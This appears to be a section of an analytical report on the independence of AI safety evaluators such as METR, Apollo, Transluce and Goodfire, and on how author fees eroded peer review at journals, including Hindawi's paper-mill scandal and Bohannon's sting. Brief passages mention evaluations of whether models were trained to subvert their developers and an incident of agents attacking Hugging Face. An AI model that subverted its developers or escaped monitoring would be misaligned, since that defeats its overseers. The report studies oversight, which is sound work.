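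METR and Apollo both do not want to be beholden to developers, but they differ on which kinds of funding to avoid. METR sees payment from a developer as a problem even when the work is done honestly. Apollo accepts fees for defined work but not gifts or investments. Apollo's view has some merit, because a contract defines each side's obligations, while a grant may create a vaguer obligation and leave the evaluator hoping for another grant. But Apollo's norms do not remove the incentive to win the next contract.

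Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and sells a platform for doing so. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI. This creates an odd conflict of interest, since a rival of OpenAI owns part of its examiner. OpenAI evidently does not see this as a serious obstacle. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

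Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to technical help than to evaluation. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Conflicts of interest matter less in that kind of job, as long as nobody later presents it as an independent assessment of OpenAI's safety.

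### Free access and computing credits

Developers also support evaluators by giving them free access to models. They normally charge for this access by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. METR describes the free tokens it receives as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes has said that several developers gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating one of their models.

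Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent. Gyges does not suggest that METR would resell the tokens, but the objection is still fair, because an evaluator that had to buy them would have less money for staff.

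But if evaluators paid the list price, donors' money would go to the developers, and an evaluator short of cash might stop a test before finding anything. Credits for a particular evaluation seem fairly harmless, since without them the developer would in effect be charging evaluators to inspect it. Free access for an evaluator's other research is harder to justify, because a developer could withdraw it after a harsh report and damage unrelated work.

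METR, Transluce and Apollo have each drawn the line in a different place:

| Kind of support | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Refuses them | Allows them and discloses them; no paid evaluations as of November 2026 | Generally asks for a fair market price |
| Grants from developers | Refuses them | Allows them and discloses them | Refuses them from organisations it evaluates |
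| Gifts from developers' staff | Refuses them | 38% of revenue in 2025 | Published norms do not mention them |
| Free tokens or computing credits | Uses them | Allows them and discloses them | Published norms do not mention them |

Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that a set proposed in 2025 covers access to models, payment that depends on results and the recusal of staff with conflicts. None of the three organisations in the table appears to accept payment tied to a favourable verdict, so the disagreement is over how much other support an evaluator can accept from developers.

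### The terms of embedded evaluation

Embedding evaluators inside a company makes the terms of the relationship more important, because they depend on the company for desks, data and conversations as well as for the model. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

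In an earlier investigation in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material for so few people, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

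Under Anthropic's current arrangements, METR works without a fee and Accenture is paid. OpenAI's four current assessors have different payment policies. METR takes no payment, Apollo usually asks for it, and Goodfire is a business. Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of 3 November, when it last updated its policy, two weeks before the agreement with OpenAI. It would have to disclose any fee it accepted.

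Both companies choose their own evaluators. In October, Anthropic set out its criteria for evaluators, including expertise and independence. It says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it is evaluating, and warns against financial or operational dependence. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Besides METR and Accenture, it works with SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

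The developer can also choose what the evaluator examines. OpenAI asked METR to search for misbehaviour in its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, training records and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. This gives METR considerable freedom to find problems that OpenAI missed, but this first assessment would not cover a worrying result in another run.

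Apollo's agreement covers a broader subject. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will then publish two reports.

Altman had promised more than these agreements provide. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them employee-level access, because each assessor receives only the resources that OpenAI considers relevant to its task. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That may well be true, but the accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

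Anthropic and OpenAI can each limit what some evaluators publish, but neither claims a general right to veto a report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

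The effect of a redaction clause can range from negligible to large. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic's redactions to the October assessment removed most of the key evidence, and readers know this only because METR was free to tell them.

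Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps careless remarks from being published as fact. But talking to employees is one of the main advantages of working inside the company, and an employee may describe a problem that left no written record. OpenAI can keep the details of such a problem out of the report by refusing to confirm them, though Apollo can report the refusal.

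Evaluators can also lose access. Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks, and both will need a new invitation to return. Anthropic has committed to a continuing arrangement with METR, but METR has no legal power to stay if the company changes its mind. Amodei had compared the plan to bank supervision, but Gyges sees a basic difference, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. These changes would make it harder for a developer to obstruct evaluators quietly, but it could still end the relationship. Preventing that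 would probably require a law or a contract that outlasts any single assessment.

Kalkar and colleagues conclude from the same facts that the spread of embedded assessors is an early sign of capture. That seems too pessimistic about embedding itself, since nobody can properly check a company's internal monitoring from outside. But the risk of capture is a good reason not to treat embedded assessors as a substitute for evaluators who answer to regulators, customers or the public.

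### The dispute over donor-funded evaluators

Critics say that evaluators such as METR are less independent than their refusal of developers' money suggests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called for frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the funding and careers of the Forum's members and found the same people and money in many places. Wealthy investors in AI companies give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

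One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the organisations he examines. Hedley previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds help support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if shareholders in oil companies funded the charities behind a supposedly independent environmental inspector. He anticipates the objection that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that evaluators need to be independent and to have the public believe that they are.

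Gyges focuses on METR and Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company of thousands.

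Gyges also argues that METR has an indirect financial link to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits he cannot prove it. METR's list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, although METR says the list leaves out many supporters.

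This chain is weaker evidence of influence than a direct payment. Each extra step makes it harder for an investor to reward or punish a particular report, and Gyges does not show that anyone tried. The personal ties are more worrying, partly because rules about donations cannot remove them. An evaluator may find it harder to tell a friend that their work is dangerous than to criticise a company.

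The evaluators mainly reply that they refuse developers' money, disclose their remaining conflicts and keep conflicted staff off the affected work. Transluce, for example, bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems. One test in METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes against it, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. But Transluce and METR apply such tests to themselves, and an evaluator deciding whether its own conflict matters is open to the same unconscious bias as one deciding whether a model is safe.

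They also have a practical defence, since few people can do this work. Barnes points out that METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments about how developers train their models, so it needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies. Former employees know where problems are likely to be. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a frontier developer might leave an evaluator with very few people who can spot a bad argument. Accounting firms can enforce strict separation partly because there are many accountants.

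METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report also counts in its favour, since it is evidence against Anthropic controlling METR's verdicts. But outsiders cannot know what METR would have written without its ties, and an evaluator can be frank about one weak argument while being too generous about another.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR on questions about both the field's science and its independence. Critics and evaluators agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The mapping study recommends more transparency and a wider range of funders, which would answer part of Bak-Coleman's complaint without disqualifying the people who now do the work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR would be paying its own reviewer, but the firm would have many other clients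 and no friends at Anthropic to protect.

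## What author fees did to journal quality control

Paid AI assessment is too new to show how payment has affected evaluators. Author-pays publishing has a longer record, and quality control there has failed in two ways. Some journals committed fraud by selling acceptance with little or no review. Several established publishers accepted many more papers and let their checks weaken as they grew. This dilution is harder to prove than fraud, and respectable firms are more likely to do it.

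### Journals that sell acceptance

Shen and Björk (2015), in *‘Predatory’ open access*, made the best-known estimate of the size of the fraudulent trade. They identified 11,873 journals using the 1 September 2014 version of the blacklist kept by Jeffrey Beall, who coined the phrase "predatory publishers". Because there were too many journals to examine by hand, they divided the publishers into four groups by size, sampled publishers from each group, and then sampled 613 journals from those publishers. When calculating totals, they gave more weight to journals that had been less likely to be selected. A simple random sample would have consisted largely of the biggest publishers' titles, nearly half of which were empty websites, and would have missed most of the one-journal publishers, which put out many more papers per title.

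They estimated that about 8,000 of the journals were active and that these published 420,000 articles in 2014, up from 53,000 in 2010. Authors paid an average of $178 per article. The low price fits the break-even formula, since a journal that neither reviews nor rejects papers has few costs to recover. The fees totaled about $74 million a year, while journal subscriptions worldwide were worth about $10.5 billion.

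Shen and Björk doubted that most of the authors were victims. They thought authors usually knew what they were buying and took a calculated risk that nobody would check. Three-quarters of the authors came from Asia and Africa. Nigerian authors published nearly 16 articles in these journals for each one in a journal indexed by Web of Science, while American authors published about one for every 17 in indexed journals.

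The estimate's main weakness is its dependence on Beall's controversial list. Shen and Björk defended the list as the only practical starting point and said that the journals they looked at usually met several of Beall's criteria, although they kept no systematic record of this. But their sample also included *Remote Sensing*, a journal from the large Swiss publisher MDPI with a respectable impact factor of 2.6. A list that mixes sham publishers with fast-growing ones that do carry out peer review will overstate the amount of fraud. The 2014 total also has a sampling standard error of about 91,000 articles. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than "several hundred thousand a year".

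Later work supports Shen and Björk's fee estimate better than their count. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, a 2017 comparison, reported an average fee of $100 in its predatory group, close to the $98 that Shen and Björk had found for publishers with a single journal. Shen and Björk also predicted that the growth would soon stop, and at one publisher it did. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* reported that output in 25 of that publisher's journals peaked at 544 papers in 2016 and was down to 298 in 2022. This is weak evidence about the market as a whole, and some customers may have moved to journals that looked better on a CV.

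Fraudsters can also buy a journal that already has a good reputation. *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* had belonged to a respectable Canadian subscription publisher for 17 years when investors of obscure background bought it. They introduced an author fee of $1,200, and the journal went from 63 articles in 2013 to more than 1,000 in 2014, which would have brought in over $1 million if every author paid in full. The journal still had its impact factor that year, because an impact factor reflects citations to papers from earlier years, so the new owners were in effect selling a reputation earned under the previous owners.

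### How special issues weakened the checks

Established publishers diluted their quality control mainly through special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme. Journals have long published a few of these. In the high-volume version, a publisher emails a researcher and offers to make them a guest editor. The guest editor, who is usually unpaid, suggests a theme, invites colleagues to contribute and decides which papers to accept. The journal's regular editors approve the plan and are supposed to supervise.

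Everyone directly involved gains when another paper is accepted. The publisher earns another fee, the author gets a publication, and the guest editor gets a fuller issue and a grateful colleague. Guest editors have less reason than regular editors to reject weak papers, because they will have left the journal by the time its reputation suffers.

A journal's editors supervise each special issue less closely as the number of issues rises. MDPI published papers in 17,777 special issues in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Quality questions as publisher's growth challenges big players*. Its journal *Sustainability* had 3,512 open at once. Paolo Crosetto, an economist who studies publishing, calculated that the journal would need 60 to 100 papers a day to fill them, and asked how good so many papers could be. MDPI's Giulia Stefenelli replied that experienced researchers start the special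 issues. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that the themes are worthless, but it doesn't explain how a journal's own editors could supervise thousands of guest editors.

Quick decisions are part of what these publishers offer, and they appeal to both authors and guest editors with deadlines. But a fast schedule leaves reviewers less time to find problems and discourages them from asking for new experiments. A former senior editor of a social science journal, commenting on an article about publishing speed, said that an open-access publisher had requested a thorough review within four days. The same reviewer pointed out flaws in a manuscript for another publisher, which published it without corrections.

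A publisher that wants volume can replace editors who reject too many papers, without setting an acceptance target. For Better Science (2018), a blog sharply critical of publishers, reported that Frontiers, another large publisher funded by author fees, had dismissed an editor, Wittich, over her rejection rate. She had previously rejected about 80% of papers as a reviewer for two journals of a microbiology society, and said nobody there complained. This is one side's account of one dismissal, but other editors who heard about it would have learned what the publisher wanted.

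Guest editors can also fill a special issue with their own work. Times Higher Education's *Guest editors use special issues to ‘publish in support of self’* describes a study of how often this happens. MDPI published 9,204 special issues in which guest editors wrote about a third of the papers or more, which was 87% of all such issues in the study. The study also found 1,781 issues in which guest editors wrote more than half of the papers and 1,230 in which they wrote more than three-quarters.

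MDPI answered such criticism in *Clarifying Editorial Oversight and Safeguards in Special Issues* (2026), saying that it monitors a 25% limit on guest editors' own papers, that an independent editorial board member handles those papers, and that guest editors cannot handle papers by their collaborators. It adds that very small issues can break the limit by accident, since one paper out of three already exceeds 25%. This may explain many of the milder cases, but it is much less convincing for issues in which guest editors wrote more than three-quarters of the papers. Thousands of issues exceed the limit, so it is not working. Special issues fell from 62% of MDPI's content in 2024 to about 55% in 2025.

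### Measuring the strain

*The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro et al., 2024) compared large publishers on five measures: growth in articles, the share of articles in special issues, the time from submission to acceptance, rejection rates, and "impact inflation". Impact inflation is a journal's average citations per paper divided by a second citation score that limits how much credit a journal can get from any single source. A high ratio suggests that much of a journal's apparent influence comes from citations by itself or a few friendly journals. The data came from public databases, from publishers, and from automated collection on publishers' websites.

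The number of indexed articles rose from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, an increase of 47%. MDPI contributed about 27% of the growth and Frontiers 11%. Older publishers also contributed substantially (Elsevier 16%), mostly by adding journals and publishing slightly more articles in each.

| Publisher | Main source of income | Growth in articles, 2016–2022 | Share in special issues, 2022 | Days to acceptance, 2022 | Rejection rate, 2022 |
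|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | Author fees | +1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% |
| Frontiers | Author fees | +675% | 69% | 72 | 48% |
| Hindawi | Author fees | +139% | 62% | 83 | 74% |
| BMC (BioMed Central) | Author fees | +73% | 10% | 162 | No data |
| PLOS (Public Library of Science) | Author fees | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% |
| Springer | Subscriptions and author fees | +52% | 3% | 157 | No data |
| Wiley | Subscriptions and author fees | +36% | 5% | 145 | No data |
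| Elsevier | Subscriptions and author fees | +41% | No data | 134 | 71% |

Acceptance times at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi became increasingly uniform, which is stronger evidence of careless review than speed alone, since a well-run journal may be fast because it wastes less time. If reviewers ask for extra experiments, a study of mice should take months longer to revise than a study of fruit flies. When papers from different fields all take about the same time, the reviewers are probably not asking for much. Hanson and colleagues also found that most publishers handled special-issue papers faster than ordinary ones, and that journals at MDPI and Hindawi with more special issues rejected fewer papers.

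Rejection rates alone turned out to be a poor guide to quality control. Hindawi had the highest rate in the table in 2022, when fraudsters were overrunning its special issues. Publishers also define rejection differently, so the rates are not strictly comparable. A high rate may mean only that a journal attracts many bad manuscripts, and it does not show whether a corrupt editor is letting particular papers through.

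While the study was still a preprint, Frontiers' executive editor criticized it in *Bad bibliometrics don't add up for research* (Fenter, 2024). He argued that the number of articles had grown linearly, not exponentially, that the number of new PhDs was a poor proxy for the number of working researchers, and that the study had not shown that special issues caused the growth. He also objected that outsiders could not check the data.

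*Response to: “Bad bibliometrics don’t add up for research”* (2024) says that Hanson and his co-authors had never blamed a single cause. It reports that an exponential curve fits the growth slightly better than a straight line, and that Frontiers' own spreadsheet showed growth of about 6% a year. Hanson and his co-authors had also estimated from scraped data that Frontiers published about 87,000 special-issue articles in 2022. Frontiers' rebuttal put the figure at 88,000, which confirmed that the scraping worked.

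Frontiers was right that the study is observational and that nobody can fully repeat the analysis, because copyright law stopped Hanson and colleagues from releasing the scraped data. They also pointed to a strong correlation between Frontiers' special-issue output and the world total, but any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate. These problems don't affect the most important finding for quality control, that publishers handled special-issue papers differently. Frontiers' reply hardly discussed that finding.

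### Hindawi

Hindawi published about 200 open-access journals. In the mid-2010s, it was notorious for persistent, fawning emails to potential authors, according to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*. Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, bought Hindawi in 2021 for $298 million.

By then, paper mills were a well-known problem. A paper mill is a business that mass-produces fabricated or worthless papers and sells them, or authorship on them, to researchers who need publications. Hindawi's special issues suited the mills because a mill could choose the guest editor who handled its papers. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist who investigated the case, explained on her blog deevybee (2023) that a corrupt guest editor could arrange fake peer reviews and then flood a journal with fraudulent papers and irrelevant citations. Some mills also made money from the fee waivers that Hindawi offered to authors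 who could not pay, presumably by charging customers for the waived fees.

Warning signs were visible at Hindawi before Wiley bought it. *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed* (Petrou, 2025) compared how long Hindawi took to accept special-issue papers and regular ones. Until 2019 the special-issue papers were about a week faster, which is normal for invited work. By the second quarter of 2020 they were 38 days faster, and by 2022 they took 67 days against 123 for regular papers. This gap is better evidence than speed alone because it compares papers within the same company. Another sign was the growth of *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, which went from about 200 papers a year to 2,429, according to *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022). Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who exposed many of the bogus papers in his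 spare time, thought a tenfold increase should alarm any publisher.

Petrou says staff first raised concerns internally two years after the gap opened. Investigators then found that the people manipulating peer review at one journal were also active at others (Retraction Watch, *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers*, 2022). Wiley announced the first 500 or so retractions in September 2022. It stopped publishing special issues from mid-October to mid-January, which cost it $9 million in revenue in one quarter. In March 2023, the owner of Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi journals from the index. Wiley later closed four journals it considered heavily compromised.

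In December 2023, Wiley told investors that Hindawi's problems had reduced its latest quarterly revenue by $18 million compared with a year earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). Wiley expected to lose $35–40 million over the financial year, and planned to drop the Hindawi name and absorb the journals into its own list. Its chief executive had left two months before. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. Retraction Watch had never recorded that many in a single year from all publishers combined, according to its *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). By June 2024 the total had passed 11,300, and Wiley had discontinued 19 of the journals, according to ISSN's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024). For comparison, Hindawi's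 indexed journals published about 39,000 articles in 2022.

Wiley said it had been caught off guard, but the blogger jamesclaims points out in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that public reports of paper-mill activity in Hindawi journals appeared before either company took notice. *The Hindawi Files. Part 3* adds that Wiley's disclosures to investors discussed risks such as the growing power of online retailers, but never paper mills. Wiley does deserve some credit for retracting on this scale, which most publishers have avoided, and for warning other publishers about the people involved.

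The case supports the claim that lax evaluators suffer when they lose their reputation, since authors stayed away and Wiley lost far more than better checks would have cost. But the losses came late and fell on the wrong people. Hindawi's previous owners had already sold the company when the scandal broke, and the corrupt guest editors had no stake in its reputation. Such losses deter people from relaxing standards only if those people will still be there to bear them.

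### Organised fraud and AI-written papers

Hindawi was an extreme case of a wider problem. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (*PNAS*, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for corrupt editors at *PLOS ONE*, the Public Library of Science's largest journal, which names the editor who handled each paper. They calculated how many retractions each of the journal's 18,329 editors would be expected to have by chance, given each year's retraction rate, and flagged those with significantly more. They did the same for papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for discussing problems in published research, and also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often.

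At *PLOS ONE*, 45 flagged editors, or 0.25% of the total, had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023, mostly sent their own submissions to each other. Authors can recommend an editor, which helps explain how such a ring could work, since opinion shopping is much more effective when the author can find an evaluator willing to collude.

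Richardson and colleagues also followed a company called ARDA that offered guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. The list grew from 14 titles in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When an index removed some of them, ARDA replaced them. One journal on HIV/AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

Richardson and colleagues' most alarming finding is that the number of suspected paper-mill products had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for scientific papers in general. They acknowledge that part of this growth may come from people getting better at detecting fraud and looking harder for it. But most fraudulent papers probably remain undetected. CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* cites an estimate that more than 400,000 published papers closely resemble known paper-mill work, over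 ten times the 32,786 suspected products collected for the study.

AI makes it easier to write a plausible bad paper. *MIRAI* (2026), a paper about predicting which research will be influential, cites a 2025 news report by Cathleen O'Grady in *Science* on a surge of low-quality papers that exploit public data sets and AI. It also cites a 2025 study by Suchak and colleagues in *PLOS Biology*, which describes an "explosion" of formulaic articles based on a single public database, the US national health survey NHANES, some with unsuitable study designs and false discoveries. Such papers may use real data and pass a plagiarism check, so a reviewer has to understand the statistics to see what is wrong.

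Journals can't solve this by banning AI, because many honest authors use it too. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), reporting on an August 2026 panel of statistics journal editors, notes that AI's contribution can range from polishing sentences to shaping a paper's substance, and that these uses are hard to separate after several rounds of revision. The surge in submissions also widens the price gap between strict and lax journals, because a strict journal now has to screen even more manuscripts for each paper it publishes.

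### Which author-pays journals stayed selective

BMC and PLOS charged authors throughout this period without copying MDPI's methods. Hanson and colleagues conclude that author fees do not by themselves cause the problem. Two publishers are a small sample, and ordinary turnaround times and use of special issues do not guarantee good reviewing. *PLOS ONE*, for example, is slow partly because of a pandemic backlog. The comparison still helps identify which safeguards are likely to matter.

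Nonprofit ownership is the most obvious explanation for why some author-pays journals avoided the worst failures of quality control. PLOS, a nonprofit, published 23% fewer articles in 2022 than in 2016, a drop that a company would have had difficulty justifying to shareholders. But BMC belongs to Springer Nature, a commercial publisher, so a journal can evidently avoid the worst failures without being a nonprofit. *PLOS ONE* also encouraged its editors to decide quickly at first, according to Luís Amaral, who was one of those editors and co-wrote the *PNAS* study, though it has since given speed less priority.

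Keeping editors away from billing seems more promising, but it has to protect their jobs as well as their pay. An editor quoted by For Better Science had described the editorial process at Frontiers as completely independent of the business side, but that independence means little if the business side can dismiss an editor for being strict. The separation also does nothing about bribes or favours from authors. The corrupt guest editors at Hindawi did not need a share of the publisher's fees because they were profiting in other ways.

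A publisher with a reputation to lose may become stricter after seeing a competitor punished. *Frontiers in Oncology* took 77 days to accept papers in July 2022, while Wiley was investigating Hindawi. A year later it took 103 days, and by late 2024 nearly 120. Its output fell from about 7,650 papers in 2022 to 3,700 in 2024. Petrou thinks that Frontiers probably added checks, although he cannot rule out other explanations, and some authors may have left for other reasons. If he is right, a publisher that depended on author fees gave up about half of one journal's income to protect its reputation. It did so only after a competitor was badly damaged, which suggests that publishers underestimate the risk to their reputations until they see an example.

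Publishers with other income can more easily turn down fees. BMC's parent company has a large subscription business, and Wiley could afford to pause Hindawi's special issues because the $18 million shortfall was small beside its total quarterly revenue of $493 million. But Wiley also had other income in 2021 and 2022, when the fraud was at its height. Diversified income helps a publisher absorb the loss of fees, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices a problem.

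The publishers differed most clearly in who made editorial decisions. BMC published 10% of its articles in special issues and PLOS 1%, while the other three published most of theirs that way. This gave a great deal of power to temporary editors whom the publishers could not closely supervise. *PLOS ONE*'s standing board of editors was infiltrated too, but the damage was much smaller. The journal had retracted 702 of its nearly 277,000 papers at the time of the *PNAS* study.

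Subscription publishers have had these failures too. Richardson and colleagues traced image-duplication cases to apparently coordinated fraud, and the cases were spread across publishers with very different business models, including Springer Nature, Wiley and Elsevier. Richardson and colleagues also found 45 IEEE conferences between 2009 and 2011 that later had more than a tenth of their papers retracted. IEEE, an engineering society, sells its proceedings to libraries, although authors usually pay to attend. Sage, which publishes many subscription journals, has retracted over 1,500 papers from one journal, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*. Subscription publishers can also profit from volume by using the growing number of articles to justify higher prices to libraries.

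Even so, author fees contributed to the problem. The three publishers in the strain study that relied most heavily on special issues were all funded by author fees, while Springer and Wiley, with mixed income, put no more than 5% of their articles in them. A subscription publisher that wants to raise prices has to wait for the next negotiation with a library, but one funded by fees is paid for each extra paper immediately. Fees made expansion through special issues unusually profitable, and so seem to have accelerated it. How much damage followed depended on whether the publisher kept control of its editors. Special issues are attracting other publishers, too. *'Special issue-ization' as a growth and revenue strategy* examines three journals that made growing use of special issues at one of the five biggest commercial publishers, and Hanson and his co-authors make a similar complaint about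 BMC's parent in The Strain on Scientific Publishing's *Springer Nature Discovers MDPI*.

### How each failure would look among AI evaluators

A sham AI certifier would sell cheap, quick certificates and rarely fail anyone. Frontier developers have little use for such a certificate at present, because the people they want to convince can tell METR from an unknown company. Smaller AI companies are likelier customers, especially if a buyer's checklist requires a safety certificate without specifying who may issue it. Compulsory audits could also create demand among frontier developers. If a regulator struck off a certifier, its owners could open another under a new name, much as ARDA replaced its journals. They could also buy a small, respected evaluator that had run out of money and keep its name, as the investors did with the cardiology journal.

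A respected evaluator that relaxed its standards would be harder to recognise, because it would still run real tests and its reports could become less reliable without containing false statements. It might take on more assessments than its senior staff could supervise and leave the judgement calls to contractors, whose position would be much like that of guest editors. It might also shorten testing periods to fit release dates, until every model got the same three weeks however new or dangerous its abilities were. Staff who pressed for more time might be moved to other projects.

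A large parent company would not necessarily prevent this. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation contract, just as Wiley could survive losing Hindawi's fees, but Wiley's size did not help it spot the problem. Someone at Accenture would need to compare how its evaluators treat different clients, for example whether they spend less time evaluating developers that buy other services from the firm.

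Such a comparison would be much harder for outsiders to make in AI evaluation than it was in publishing. Petrou could calculate Hindawi's acceptance times from thousands of dated papers, and the *PNAS* study could identify 45 editors because *PLOS ONE* had published hundreds of thousands of articles and retracted some of the bad ones. An AI evaluator may publish only a handful of reports a year, on models that differ from one another, and there is no established practice of retracting incorrect ones. Its standards could slowly decline for years before outsiders had enough data to detect it.

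## Test submissions and blacklists

Even without years of data, outsiders can sometimes detect that a journal has stopped vetting papers. They can submit a paper they know to be bad and see whether it is accepted. They can also collect complaints and publish a blacklist of journals to avoid. Critics of author-pays journals tried both, and a US regulator took one large publisher to court.

### Bohannon's fake cancer paper

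A Nigerian biologist submitted a paper on mosquitoes to a journal whose publisher's website did not mention fees. After accepting it, the journal asked her for $150. Her complaint reached John Bohannon, a journalist, who decided to find out how many fee-charging journals reviewed papers at all. He published the results in October 2013 as *Science*'s *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*

Bohannon wrote a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. He used a computer program to swap in different molecules, lichens and cell types, producing hundreds of versions with the same data and errors. One graph supposedly showed that larger doses had larger effects, but the effect was the same at every dose. The imaginary researchers dissolved the molecule in alcohol, which kills cells, but gave none to the untreated cells used for comparison. In a second experiment, on whether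 the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, they did not irradiate the comparison cells.

Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard checked that a competent reviewer would catch these mistakes. They also helped Bohannon make the paper duller, because the data in early drafts were strange enough to look like a possible discovery. He invented the authors and their African institutions because he expected editors who found no trace of them online to be less suspicious than if the authors had claimed to be American.

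Bohannon chose his targets from the journals indexed in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) and the blacklist kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. He removed journals that did not publish in English or charge a standard author fee, and publishers with no suitable scientific journal. That left 304 publishers, of which 167 were only in the DOAJ, 121 were only on Beall's list and 16 were on both. Between January and August 2013 he sent one paper to each publisher, choosing its journal closest to the paper's subject. If a reviewer noticed a serious flaw, Bohannon added more photographs of lichens and resubmitted the paper without correcting the flaw.

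By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of those that reached a decision had wrongly accepted it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned. Reviewers recognised any of the scientific problems in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway, as one would expect if the fee was influencing the decision.

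Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ. Journals from well-known companies accepted it too, including a Sage journal that asked for no scientific changes and sent an invoice for $3,100. *PLOS ONE* rejected it and was the only journal to raise its possible ethical problems.

Critics complained that Bohannon had not tested any subscription journals. Brembs, a neurobiologist who blogs about publishing, did so the day after the article appeared. Bohannon replied in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that he had asked how many fee-charging publishers kept their promise to review papers. He said nobody needs to test horses to find out how many zebras have a disease. His test does show that many fee-charging publishers did not do what they charged for, but it cannot show that the fees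 were the reason. David Roos, the biologist who had passed on the original complaint, suspected that subscription journals would have done just as badly. *The Science Peer Review Sting*, a commentary from the time, agreed that a comparison was needed but expected the fee-charging journals to come out worse.

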